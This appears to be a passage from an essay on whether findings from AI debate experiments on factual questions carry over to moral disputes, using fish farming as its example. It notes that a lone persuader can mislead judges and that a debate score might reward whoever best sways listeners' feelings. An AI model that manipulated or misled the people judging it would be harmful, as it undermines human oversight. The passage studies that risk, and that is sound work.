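When a moral dispute depends on facts, such as what happens to fish on farms, the results from factual questions apply almost directly. People will probably judge such claims better after hearing both sides, as they did on the science questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and a lone persuader will probably be able to mislead them. Judging these claims better is useful whatever people value, because an argument with a false premise is a bad argument.

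Researchers could also test the reasoning in moral arguments by planting a flaw, such as a contradiction or an irrelevant premise, in an argument about fish and seeing whether its score fell. Landes and colleagues' third experiment was a crude version of this test. People rejected absurd reasons, which suggests that some ability to recognise bad arguments carries over, but removing the reasons altogether made little difference.

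Results from factual questions fail to carry over to the value part of a moral question, because listeners can't look up the answer. Suppose, as a moral realist would, that a fish's pain has a right moral weight, and that listeners judge it correctly half the time, whether or not they get the facts right. If debate raised their accuracy on the facts from 60% to 80%, the share who got both parts right would rise only from 30% to 40%, and even perfect accuracy on the facts couldn't raise it above 50%.

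Failures on factual questions therefore carry over to moral ones better than successes do. If a score rewards false claims about fish farms, it will mislead people about eating fish, however much pain should count. But even a score that never rewarded a false claim could favour whoever was best at making listeners pity the fish or stop caring about them.
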